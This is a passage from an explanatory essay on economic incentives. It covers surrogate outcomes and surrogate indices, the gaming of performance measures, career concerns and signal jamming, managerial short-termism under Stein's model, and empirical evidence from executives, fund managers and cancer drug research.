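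Because the investigators assigned patients at random, the difference in deaths is strong evidence that the drugs killed people. A weak effect on the surrogate is unlikely to explain the result, since a drug had already suppressed the extra beats in every patient compared. Extra beats were linked to death in patients who took no drug, but that link did not predict what would happen when doctors suppressed the beats with these drugs.

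### Combining several early outcomes

One early measure rarely captures every way a treatment affects the final outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore combine several into a surrogate index, which is the final outcome predicted from all of them.

The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment that records who received the treatment and everyone's early outcomes, but not their final outcomes. The second covers other people and includes both their early and final outcomes, though it may not show who was treated. Researchers use the second set to estimate how early outcomes predict the final one. They then use that estimate to predict the final outcome for everyone in the experiment, and compare the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

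In the simplest version, the formula is a weighted sum. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that, in the second data set, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each additional point in mathematics and 1 percentage point higher for each additional point in reading. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. The weights come from the data, so no one has to judge which test matters more.

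The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The treated and untreated people in the experiment are comparable, at least after adjusting for their recorded characteristics. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** The early outcomes together meet Prentice's criterion.
- **Comparability.** The same early outcomes and background predict the same final outcome in both data sets.

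Athey and colleagues point out that researchers had rarely stated the third assumption, although anyone who uses an old relationship to judge a new treatment relies on it. Their example is a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If its past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were probably interested in the product. A "clickbait" advertisement would attract many clicks from people who don't want to buy, so the old formula would overstate its sales. Adding the time visitors spend on the website would reduce the error, since those who were tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

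Athey and colleagues tried the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California program that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside County had 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in a control group, and the researchers had nine years of employment records for both groups. Riverside pressed people to take any job they could find. The second data set covered 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, where the programs emphasized training more.

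Over the nine years, the Riverside program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to estimate this effect from the early quarters alone, using employment, earnings and welfare receipt as surrogates. For comparison, they also calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect in those quarters will last for the full nine years.

| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
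|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters the index was within half a point of the true figure, while the naive estimate was almost twice the true figure. The program's effect was large at first and then faded, and the index accounted for this because some early jobs at the other sites had not lasted either. The results for earnings were similar. The true effect was $249 a quarter, and after six quarters the index gave $239 and the naive estimate was $327.

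The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew the long-term effect when they identified six quarters as enough. Someone using the method at the time would have seen the estimate climb from 1.1 to 4.2 to 6.1 without knowing where it would stop. The surrogates were also unusually close to the final outcome because they included the first few quarters of the same employment record, an overlap that early test scores and adult earnings don't have.

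With the full records, the researchers could also test their assumptions. Surrogacy failed badly with a single quarter of data. Among people with the same early outcomes and background, those in the program still had an employment rate 5.2 points higher over the nine years. With six quarters, this gap fell to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, a difference too large to put down to chance. The index may have worked anyway because a gap that affects the treated and control groups equally cancels out of the difference between them.

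None of these tests is possible before the final outcomes arrive. Athey and colleagues prove that the two original data sets, however large, can never contradict the three assumptions. The estimates also depend heavily on those assumptions. Without assuming surrogacy, six quarters of Riverside data were consistent with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without assuming comparability, the range was from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 19.4. The researchers suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that a new program could use one from similar programs.

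### When someone is paid for the surrogate

Such a library would be more useful to a principal for evaluating a program than for paying people for results. A surrogate that researchers validated on records from a time when nobody was rewarded for raising it may fail once people are. The statistical work on surrogates deals mainly with whether an early measure predicts a treatment's effect, while the economic work on distortion deals with what agents do once they gain from raising a measure.

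The example of the three programmers shows why. The bonus is the treatment, the feature count is the surrogate and the software's value is the outcome. A programmer with a count of 3 contributed 12 units of value before the bonus, but a programmer with the same count contributes 6 after it, if all respond equally. Prentice's criterion therefore fails, because one cannot predict value from the count without knowing whether the bonus was in force. The employer could not have discovered this from the records from before the bonus, in which the count predicted value perfectly.

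Athey and colleagues argue that using several tests as surrogates can reduce the problem of "teaching to the test". That is plausible if the easiest ways to raise one score do not raise the others. But the weights in an index reflect what predicted the outcome among people who had no reason to game the measures, so they may be wrong for a bonus. Suppose the employer also had a rough measure of tidiness. The feature count alone predicted value perfectly, so his index would give tidiness no weight, even though tidiness is the work he most needs to reward once he starts paying for features.

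### Testing a measure after it is switched on

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke proposed a way to detect gaming from data. Agents usually hide gaming, so they look for its effect on the correlation between the measure and the goal. A researcher calculates this correlation before the principal starts rewarding the measure and again afterward. If the correlation falls, the measure is distorted.

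They applied the test to the federal job-training program, whose first measures had correlated poorly with the effect of training on earnings. In the early 1990s the Department of Labor began judging centers by whether trainees had a job three months after they left, rather than on the day they left. Centers could not manipulate this measure as easily by choosing a closing date, but evidence included by Heckman and colleagues suggests that some offered "quick fixes", such as transportation allowances, that helped people stay employed until the follow-up date. An allowance might help a trainee, but it could also use up money that would have done more for her long-term earnings.

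The published version of the study, *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (2008), reports evidence consistent with distortion when the program introduced the new measures. Sloof and van Praag describe the support as weak. The result is therefore better evidence that the test can be carried out than that these measures did much damage.

A fall in correlation also does not show what kind of distortion is present. The agent may be doing useful work in the wrong proportions or gaming the measure in ways that reduce value. Sloof and van Praag explain that the covariance can distinguish the two. Unlike the correlation, it depends on how widely the measure and the goal vary as well as on how closely they move together. In Courty and Marschke's model, a fall in covariance implies gaming if the new scheme is at least as strong overall as the old one.

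The test can detect distortion only if some agents respond to the bonus more than others, as in the last column of the table. When all three programmers respond equally, the correlation between features and value is 1 both before and after the bonus, and the covariance does not change either. The employer would find no sign of distortion, although each extra feature now brings him a quarter of the value he expected.

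The correlation can also fall when nobody has changed what they do. A company may adopt a measure just after a period in which it happened to track value unusually well, and the correlation would then probably drop back. Sloof and van Praag faced this problem when they applied the test to Economic Value Added, a measure that many US companies adopted for executive bonuses in the mid-1990s. Economic Value Added is roughly a company's after-tax operating profit minus a charge for the capital it uses. A company with a profit of $15 million and capital of $100 million, charged at 10 percent, would score $5 million.

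The researchers compared companies that adopted Economic Value Added with similar companies that did not, and treated shareholders' returns relative to other companies as the goal. They used one comparison group to account for changes in the economy and another to account for companies adopting the measure at a favorable time. They concluded that the measure was distorted and that executives gamed it. However, they calculated it from published accounts and left out all the adjustments used in the official version. They also caution that it may still be less distorted than the alternatives, since any measure a company could realistically use would probably fail the same test.

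## Why do people game a measure that no contract rewards?

An employer who finds that every available measure is distorted could stop paying for results and offer a fixed salary. The maintainer might still chase the feature count, because if employers treat it as evidence of her ability, a high count this year raises the salary she can ask for next year. Economists call such incentives career concerns. They need no contract, because they come from what present performance leads others to believe about a person's ability. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers may teach to the test even where schools pay no bonus for scores, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a raise.

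Economists first saw career concerns as a solution. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers would work hard to protect their reputations, so a competitive job market would often make incentive contracts unnecessary. Holmstrom modeled this argument formally in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first published in 1982) and found that it holds only under narrow conditions.

### A two-year career

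Suppose the maintainer works for two years, and employers fix her salary at the start of each. Her output in a year is

y = q + e + noise,

where q is her ability, e is her effort and the noise averages zero. Nobody knows her ability, including her. Everyone starts with the same estimate of it, m. After the first year employers see her output, but not how much of it came from ability, effort or luck. They compete to hire her, so her second salary equals the output they now expect from her.

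In the second year she has no later salary to think about, so she makes no effort. In the first year, employers expect some effort e*. They subtract it from her output and treat the rest as evidence of her ability. Their new estimate is

(1 − k)·m + k·(y − e*),

where k is the weight they give to the new evidence. If precision means one divided by the variance, k is the precision of the noise divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of the original estimate. Employers therefore give her output more weight when it depends less on luck, and less weight when they already know her ability well.

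One more unit of effort raises her output by 1 and her next salary by k. If she values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, she works until the marginal cost of effort reaches δk. With equal precisions, k is ½, so if δ is 0.9, her return to effort is 0.45. For her to choose the efficient effort, the return would have to be 1, because each unit of effort adds 1 to output. If effort e costs her ½e², she chooses 0.45 when the efficient level is 1.

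*Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects an error in Holmstrom's original formula for a long career. The formula counted a return to effort from the current year, although this year's effort cannot change a salary that employers have already set. In the two-year example, it would give 1.45 instead of 0.45. The corrigendum starts the sum a year later and shows that Holmstrom's results remain qualitatively the same.

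### Why the agent cannot stop

Suppose employers initially estimate the maintainer's ability at 10 and expect her effort to add 0.45 to her output. She produces 12.45. They subtract 0.45 to get 12, then average this with their earlier estimate to get 11. Her effort does not inflate the new estimate, because they subtracted all of it.

If she had made no effort, she would have produced 12. Employers would still have subtracted 0.45 and arrived at an estimate of 10.775. She would have lost salary worth about 0.20 to her today, and avoided effort equivalent to a loss of only about 0.10. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, compare such a manager to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who must run as fast as possible just to stay in place.

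Economists call this behavior signal jamming. Agents take hidden actions to influence what observers infer from a measure, even when observers expect this and correct for it. Jeremy Stein later used this idea to explain why managers might inflate current earnings.

The effort in this example is useful, but the reasoning also applies to worthless activity. If the maintainer can raise her count by splitting one feature into two, a unit of splitting has the same return of 0.45 as a unit of real work. She therefore splits features, and employers discount her count because they expect this. They still judge her ability correctly on average, but the time she spends on splitting is wasted. Holmstrom gives the example of students who work hard for good grades in a world where schooling adds nothing to their productivity.

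To make the correct allowance, employers must know how easily she can split features and how much she cares about her future salary, and the model assumes that they do. Real employers may subtract too little, or subtract the same amount from everyone when some programmers split more than others. They may also overreact to the latest results. Hermalin and Weisbach cite psychological research showing that people tend to give new evidence too much weight compared with what they already knew. Such overreaction would make the incentive stronger than the model predicts.

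### How the incentive changes over a career

In a longer career, one good year raises every later salary. Hermalin and Weisbach calculate that with a ten-year career, equal precisions and a discount factor of 0.9, the return to effort in the first year is about 1.35, which exceeds the efficient return of 1, so the agent overworks.

| Year | Weight of that year's output in the next salary | Return to effort |
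|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | none | 0 |

The return falls partly because the agent has fewer future salaries left to influence, and partly because employers learn her ability, so each new result changes their minds less. This learning alone would eventually reduce effort to zero, even in a career with no fixed end.

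Fama's conclusion is closer to correct if ability changes over time, because employers then never finish learning about it. In Holmstrom's version, ability shifts by a random amount each year and the return to effort settles at a constant level. With a discount factor of 0.9, that level is 0.85 if the yearly shifts in ability have the same variance as the noise in output, and 0.46 if their variance is a hundredth as large. In both cases, the return approaches 1 as the agent becomes more patient, and at 1 reputation alone produces efficient effort.

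This result requires an agent who does not mind risk, and output that rises by the same amount with each unit of ability or effort. Holmstrom considers these conditions quite restrictive. For example, if employers move people who seem able into jobs where ability matters more, people can earn more by looking able than their work is worth, and they will overwork.

### When one result arrives before the hiring decision

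The model also assumes that output captures everything the employer wants. Suppose the maintainer divides her time between writing features and tidying the code. Employers see her feature count at the end of the first year, before they set her second salary. They don't learn how easy her code is to change until a year later, when her two-year career is over. The return to writing features is still 0.45, but the return to tidying is zero.

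Reputation now acts like a bonus of 0.45 per feature. With the costs from the earlier bonus example, the maintainer's effort on features rises from 0.67 to 1.27 and her effort on maintainability falls from 0.67 to 0.37. The best bonus in that example was zero if maintainability is worth twice as much as features. Now she will neglect maintainability even on a fixed salary, and her employer would have to fine her 0.45 per feature to cancel the effect of her reputation.

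*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) describes the flow of information from an agent's actions to the market's assessment as crucial to career incentives. The maintainer's incentives improve if late information arrives while employers are still judging her. Suppose she works for three years, and the state of her first-year code becomes clear at the end of year two. When employers set her third-year salary, they have two feature counts and one assessment of her code. If all three are equally precise measures of her ability, each gets a weight of ¼. First-year effort then has a return of 0.65 on features and 0.20 on tidying.

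Tidying is still the weaker investment because it affects only the third salary, and by then employers have also learned from two feature counts. A more precise assessment of her code can make up for much of the delay. If it were four times as precise as a yearly count, the returns would be 0.57 for features and 0.46 for tidying. But tidying can raise her pay only if whoever sets it sees the assessment and knows that she wrote the code. If she moves to a company that cannot inspect her old work, her tidying will not improve her reputation there.

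Dechow and Sloan similarly found that executives were less inclined to invest in research and development near the end of their careers. They attributed this to pay tied to short-run results. Hermalin and Weisbach point out that career concerns would produce the same pattern, because an executive who retires before the research produces results gains no reputation from it.

### Avoiding projects that reveal ability

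Reputation can also affect which projects a manager proposes. In an example from Holmstrom, talented managers' projects succeed more often than other managers' projects. Suppose employers think a manager has a 50 percent chance of being talented, and that his project would succeed 80 percent of the time if he is talented and 40 percent of the time if he isn't. A success would raise their estimate to 67 percent and a failure would lower it to 25 percent. The overall chance of success is 60 percent, so the weighted average of the two estimates is still 50 percent.

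If his future pay rises in proportion to that estimate, the project makes his income riskier without raising its average. A manager who dislikes risk would therefore rather claim that he found no worthwhile project, even when he has found one that would be very profitable for the company. A fixed salary does not solve this, because other employers would outbid the company for a manager whose projects succeed.

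In a second example, even a manager who does not mind risk stops investing. Only he knows the project's chance of success in talented hands, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The company would like him to invest whenever it exceeds 50 percent. If employers believe he follows this rule, they assume that the projects he chooses have an average chance of 75 percent in talented hands, and they judge failures against that average. Investing therefore helps his reputation only if his project's chance is above 75 percent. Once employers realize this, they expect an average of 87.5 percent, so he needs a project with a chance above that. The threshold keeps rising in this way, and the only stable outcome is that he never invests.

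That result is extreme, and Holmstrom gives reasons why the problem may be milder in practice. A manager who knows he is better than employers think may take risks to prove it. Hermalin and Weisbach also show that a risk-averse manager prefers the riskiest project when employers can see how risky each one is, because they will infer little about him from its result. If employers cannot see the risk, he prefers the safest project and may give up a higher expected return to get it.

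### Agencies with several missions

Government officials rarely receive large bonuses, so much of their motivation comes from their careers. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, find that giving an agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives. The two-year model can show why. Suppose an official's ability shows equally in two tasks, and the public sees both results. The public gives each result a weight of one third, instead of the one half it would give a single result, because the other result is also evidence of ability. The return to effort on either task is 0.30, compared with 0.45 for an official with a single task. If how tiring the work is depends only on total effort, the official with two tasks does less work overall.

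The loss is greater when outsiders do not know which mission an agency is pursuing. A poor result on one task may mean that officials lack ability or that they were busy with another task. Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, uses this argument to warn against making central banks responsible for climate policy as well as inflation. Officials could excuse a failure on one goal by pointing to the other. They might also neglect the original mission if the new one matters more to politicians who influence their careers. Tirole accepts that a central bank may have to go beyond its mission in an unforeseen crisis, but he thinks climate change is no longer unforeseen.

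Dewatripont and colleagues also find that specialization strengthens officials' incentives. The software company could therefore hire one programmer to write features and another to maintain the code. The second would no longer gain by neglecting maintenance to write features, but her reputation would still depend on someone assessing the code before her next salary review.

### Replacing reputation with pay

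Gibbons and Murphy (1991) argue in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* that employers should consider the combined incentive from reputation and pay. Because reputation motivates people less as they approach retirement, this implies that performance pay should be strongest for workers close to retirement. They found support for this in data on chief executives, whose pay depended more on company performance at the end of their careers.

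The pattern could also arise because successful executives tend to gain power over their boards. Kahn and Sherer found the opposite pattern at one industrial company, where bonuses depended more on performance evaluations for managers with less seniority. That result might still fit with career concerns, because performance pay and reputation reinforce each other under some assumptions.

When concern for reputation misdirects people's effort, performance pay can correct this only if it uses a good enough measure. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, everyone can observe the agent's true contribution, but the employer can write a contract only on a cruder measure. If that measure is undistorted and the agent does not mind risk, the right bonus fully offsets the effects of reputation. If the measure is distorted, the bonus encourages a different mix of work and cannot offset those effects without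 a loss.

Kaarbøe and Olsen suggest this may explain some bureaucratic promotion rules. An employer who promotes whoever seems most talented encourages people to work on anything that makes them look talented, whether or not it is useful. Promoting strictly on verifiable results removes that incentive but risks promoting the less able candidate.

### Evidence from executives and fund managers

Researchers cannot observe effort, so they test the theory indirectly. It predicts, for example, that a good year should raise pay for several years afterward. Boschen and Smith found that strong company performance raised a chief executive's pay for the next four to five years, with a total effect roughly ten times the immediate one. Hedge fund managers also benefit from a good reputation, because good returns attract new investors, who pay fees. Hermalin and Weisbach describe a study by Lim and others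 which found that this indirect reward is about three times as large as the direct reward from profit shares and the managers' own investments.

*Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) followed 453 managers of stock funds in the early 1990s to see whether career concerns change behavior. It counted a manager as terminated if he lost his fund and did not go on to manage more money elsewhere. This happened to 15.5 percent of managers a year, though some may have left by choice. For a manager of average age, about 44, a return ten percentage points below average raised the probability of termination by about 7 points. For a manager ten years younger, the increase was 14 points, as one would expect if employers knew less about younger managers' ability.

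Younger managers also had more to lose from a bad year than to gain from a good one. Among those under 45, trailing the market by ten percentage points raised the probability of termination by about 17 percentage points, while beating it by ten lowered the probability by only about 3. A 35-year-old who trailed the market with an unusual mix of industries was about 4.5 percentage points more likely to be terminated than one who did equally badly with a typical mix.

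Younger managers behaved as these incentives would suggest. A manager ten years younger than average held an industry mix about 11 percent closer to the typical fund's. Younger managers also took less stock-specific risk. The results fit theories in which managers ignore their own information and copy others to protect their reputations.

The study does not show that investors lost money as a result. In separate work, Chevalier and Ellison found fairly weak evidence that younger managers earn better returns, which may mean that they work harder. The termination rates also do not prove that fund companies were learning about ability. Older managers may be harder to dismiss, and companies may fire managers after a bad year to please investors. A young manager who wants to keep his job has the same reason for caution whichever explanation is right.

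Career concerns can also make new managers eager to reveal their ability. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options* models fund managers who choose between short-term and long-term investments. Short-term investments show sooner whether a manager has skill, which appeals to newcomers because they can leave the industry if the results are bad and attract more money if the results are good. In the model, many new and unskilled managers compete for short-term opportunities, while a few experienced and skilled managers add substantial value through long-term ones. The paper reports that data on US mutual funds confirm its predictions.

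## Do company managers give up long-run value to meet near-term numbers?

Shareholders own a company's profits for as long as it lasts, but they can see only what it has earned so far. They use current earnings to forecast later ones, and their forecast sets the share price. A manager who cares about the share price therefore has a reason to raise this year's earnings, even if that lowers earnings in future years. Economists call this sacrifice of later earnings managerial myopia or short-termism.

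*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) showed that managers may give up long-run value to inflate current earnings even in an efficient market, where investors know they do this and discount the figures. Many economists had doubted this because they thought managers who could not fool anyone would stop trying.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

In Stein's model, a company's "natural" earnings are what it would earn each year if its manager never shifted profit between years. Part of any change in them lasts and part disappears after a year, and nobody can observe the two parts separately.

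The manager can raise this year's earnings by an amount b if he gives up c(b) next year. Reported earnings are therefore

e = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b).

The first dollar the manager borrows costs 1 + r next year, where r is the return that shareholders require, so borrowing it does no harm. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager gives up the least profitable projects first and then better ones.

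A software company borrows from its future earnings if it tells its maintainer to stop tidying the code and write features all year. Sales rise now, but changes to the code take longer next year. Stein's examples include spending too little on client service and charging high prices that lose the company market share. Investors cannot see this borrowing because the accounts do not distinguish neglected code or clients from genuine savings.

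The company pays out its earnings each year as a dividend. The manager owns shares, sells a fraction π of them after the dividend, and expects to keep the rest. Suppose π is a tenth, r is 10 percent, and investors raise their forecast for every future year by α = 20 cents when earnings are a dollar higher than expected.

Suppose the manager owns the whole company, which simplifies the arithmetic because his gains and losses are proportional to his stake. Investors trust him not to borrow, but he secretly borrows $1 million. Investors raise their forecast by $200,000 a year, which adds $2 million to the company's market value. He receives an extra $1 million in dividends and an extra $200,000 for the tenth of the company he sells. Next year's earnings fall by $1.1 million, but he will then own only nine tenths of the company, so the loss costs him $900,000 in today's money. He gains $300,000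 overall, so an arrangement in which he never borrows and investors believe him cannot last.

He goes on borrowing until the last dollar costs him as much as it brings in:

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r),

where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed. Here it is $1.47. In other words, he passes up any hidden investment that returns less than 47 percent, although shareholders would want him to make every investment that returns more than 10 percent.

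### Why the company loses even though investors are not fooled

Suppose the cost of each extra dollar the manager borrows from next year's earnings rises steadily from $1.10 to $1.47 as his borrowing reaches $10 million. He then borrows $10 million every year and gives up $12.83 million the year after. Investors can work this out, so they add the $2.83 million difference back to reported earnings to recover the natural figure, and they value the company correctly. But each year's borrowing still destroys $1.67 million of value, because giving up $12.83 million next year is equivalent to losing $11.67 million today.

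The manager would be worse off if he stopped borrowing. Reported earnings this year would be $10 million lower, and investors, who would not see that he had stopped, would attribute the shortfall to a weaker business. They would cut their forecast by $2 million a year, and the company's market value would fall by $20 million. He would lose $10 million in dividends and $2 million on the shares he sells, and save only $10.5 million in today's money on next year's earnings. The same signal jamming keeps the maintainer working for her reputation, but here the wasted resources belong to shareholders. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would prefer no borrowing, but the manager cannot prove that he has stopped.

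The formula also shows what makes the loss larger. The table gives the lowest return at which the manager would make a hidden investment when shareholders require 10 percent.

| Share of his stock he sells each year (π) | If α = 0.2 | If α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 27% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 83% |
| 20% | 93% | 175% |

The figures are probably too high, because the manager in the model acts as if he will keep his remaining shares forever. He will actually sell more of them next year, when the borrowing has lowered earnings. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

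Even when the manager does not plan to sell his shares, the fraction π is higher if a takeover might force him to give them up at the market price, if the company will need to issue new shares, or if his pay depends on the current price.

The weight α depends on how much of the variation in earnings is lasting. α is 0.2 if the variance of lasting changes is a twentieth of the variance of temporary ones, and 0.5 if it is half. So a more informative measure makes the problem worse, because investors react to it more strongly. A biotechnology start-up with nothing to sell is under little pressure to raise its earnings, because investors can learn almost nothing about its future from them, while a mature manufacturer is under much more pressure.

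The borrowing must also be hard to see. Stein gives the suggestive case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology firms. At first the accounts carried these investments at cost, so the firms' early losses did not reduce Analog's reported profit. A change in accounting rules in 1985 brought the losses into Analog's income statement. The subsidiary's new investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's own research spending continued to grow quickly. This is only one company, and the fall could have had other causes, such as a shortage of good start-ups.

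Stein warns that accounting data may never settle whether managers sacrifice long-run value to meet near-term numbers. Investors can easily see spending on a new factory, so managers have little to gain by cancelling one. Managers are most likely to sacrifice the investments that investors can't easily see, which are also the hardest for researchers to measure.

### What executives say they would do

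In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) report on a survey answered by financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, at 401 companies. Of these executives, 78 percent said they would give up economic value in exchange for smooth earnings. A majority also said they would avoid starting a profitable project if it meant missing the quarter's consensus forecast, which is the average of analysts' predictions.

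The 78 percent is the share of executives who said they would make small or moderate sacrifices in value to smooth earnings. Later authors often misquote it as the share who would sacrifice value to hit an earnings target. The executives preferred such sacrifices to legal accounting adjustments, perhaps because the Enron scandal had made any adjustment look suspicious. Their main motives were the share price and their own reputations, and bonuses mattered less.

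Most of these managers thought they were making the right choice. They expected a miss of even a cent or two per share to alarm investors, who would assume that any healthy company could have found the money to avoid it and that this one must be hiding trouble. This is close to Stein's trap, in which investors expect every company to boost its near-term earnings, so one that doesn't looks worse than it is.

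The survey is good evidence that the pressure exists and that executives know that giving in to it sacrifices long-run value, but it is weaker evidence of how much they give up. Only 10.4 percent of those approached responded, and people's answers about what they would do may not match what they have done. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006) concludes that companies striving to hit targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds did, but a survey of willingness only weakly supports that comparison.

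Other surveys support the same conclusion. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites work by Poterba and Summers in which companies demanded higher returns on new projects than their cost of capital justified. Stein's formula predicts this, but a company might also require high returns to offset optimistic forecasts from its staff.

### What happens when executives' shares vest

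Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, looked at what chief executives did. Companies often pay them in shares and options that vest, meaning they can be sold, only after several years. Executives then tend to sell some of the shares to spread their risk, so the amount vesting in a quarter is a rough measure of Stein's π. That amount depends mostly on grants made years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's investment opportunities that quarter.

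When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock in the same quarter, 16 percent above the average. Growth in research and capital spending fell by an annualized 0.2 percent of the company's assets, or 11 percent of the average rate of investment. Companies were also more likely to issue good news about coming earnings, and executives' sales clustered just after it. Earnings were more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a narrow margin, but not by a wide one. In an earlier version of the study, Edmans and colleagues found that investors reacted less to these narrow successes than to others, as expected from Stein's model.

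The harder question is whether the cuts did any damage. Executives may overspend to make their companies bigger, in which case caring about the share price would curb the waste. Or boards may have scheduled the vesting for quarters in which they expected fewer good projects. Edmans and colleagues found the same pattern using only grants at least two years old, and few boards can forecast a particular quarter that far ahead. They also found no improvement in costs or sales growth, though one might expect some if the executives were making the company more efficient.

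These tests are indirect because the data measure how much a company invests, not how good the investments were. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (2019) acknowledges this gap and uses the same vesting measure to study share buybacks and acquisitions, where later returns are observable. Both were more common when more equity vested, and shareholders' returns over the following years were lower. This is closer to evidence of lost value, though it concerns buybacks and acquisitions rather than cuts in research.

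### Is the damage visible in the whole economy?

Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) estimates what earnings targets cost the US economy. Companies that just met analysts' forecasts had slower growth in research spending than companies that just missed, and managers who just missed received lower pay. This comparison cannot give a national total, because other companies may take up the research that one company drops, so Terry built a model of the economy and fitted it to the data. In the model, the pressure to meet targets lowers growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and welfare by about 1 percent. It also has a benefit, because it restrains managers who would otherwise spend shareholders' money for their own benefit.

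The economist Michael Jensen had long argued that pressure from takeovers and demanding shareholders is useful because it disciplines managers, and that managers complain about it because they want to be left alone. He also cited a study by McConnell and Muscarella in which share prices rose when companies announced more investment, except in the oil industry. Young companies such as the biotechnology firm Genentech had high share prices while they were losing money.

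Impatient traders might still reward long-term investment. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that if a company announces a plan to modernize its factories and investors believe in it, the share price rises at once, so someone who sells the next day gains without waiting for the new machines. Investors also do not always want current profit. Aghion and Stein (2008) describe the choice between sales growth and profit margins as a multitasking problem, in which investors can shift their emphasis from one to the other. If investors reward growth, a company may neglect its costs rather than its long-term investment.

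Stein replies to Jensen that a rise in the share price when a company announces an investment does not show that its managers invest enough. If managers accept only projects that return more than 47 percent, any project they announce must be exceptionally good, and the price should rise. The more good projects they reject, the better the news when they accept one. On start-ups, he replies that their current earnings carry little information, so their experience does not apply to mature companies. Both replies are sound, but they show only that the evidence is consistent with the theory, not that managers underinvest.

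Steven Kaplan, in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), finds little sign of the damage that short-termism should have caused. Critics have complained about it since around 1980, so if they were right, company profits should have suffered by now, but US profits were near record highs. Investors who can wait, such as venture capital funds, should also have made extraordinary returns from the good projects that listed companies rejected, and Kaplan finds that they did not. Mark Roe, a legal scholar, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that US research spending has risen as a share of the economy, and that the stock market has valued technology companies with distant profits most highly. Investment in physical capital has been weak, but also in countries where stock markets matter less.

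These arguments are strong against the claim that short-termism has crippled American business, but much weaker against an estimate like Terry's. Nobody could see a loss of 0.05 percentage points a year in national figures, because growth varies by far more than that for other reasons. Research spending has risen, but it might have risen faster without the pressure. The harm found in studies of individual companies may therefore be real even if Kaplan and Roe are right that it is not visible.

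### When the delay itself discourages investment

A company may neglect long projects even if its manager never inflates a number. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied this problem in cancer drug development in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). Companies usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. Patients with advanced cancer have short life expectancies, so a trial can show this fairly soon. Trials of drugs for early-stage cancer or prevention may last many years.

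Investors or managers may be too impatient to wait for a long trial, as in Stein's model. A longer trial also leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition, because a patent runs for 20 years from the date of filing and companies usually file before trials begin. Even a company that didn't mind waiting would therefore favor drugs for patients who will die sooner, since those trials are shorter.

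Budish and colleagues found less research on cancers whose patients survive longer, and the pattern was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones. Longer survival could also reduce research because there may be less need for new drugs. Comparing blood cancers helps separate this explanation from the effect of long trials. Regulators have long accepted surrogates for blood cancers, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood, so trials need not wait for deaths, and the gap in research does not appear. The researchers estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long delays.

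That total depends on assumptions about how many drugs the missing research would have produced and how well they would have worked. The study also cannot separate the distortion caused by impatience from the distortion caused by patents. It does show that refusing to use interim measures can do harm, because insisting on the final outcome can mean that nobody develops a drug. Trusting a bad surrogate can also do harm, as it did when doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide and the drugs killed patients.

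### Would less frequent reporting help?

If quarterly earnings reports cause the pressure, regulators could require them less often. US companies have to file a financial report after each of the first three quarters and a longer one for the full year. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed letting companies replace the three quarterly reports with a single one at mid-year. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) lists the change as a proposed rule, and it was still one on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

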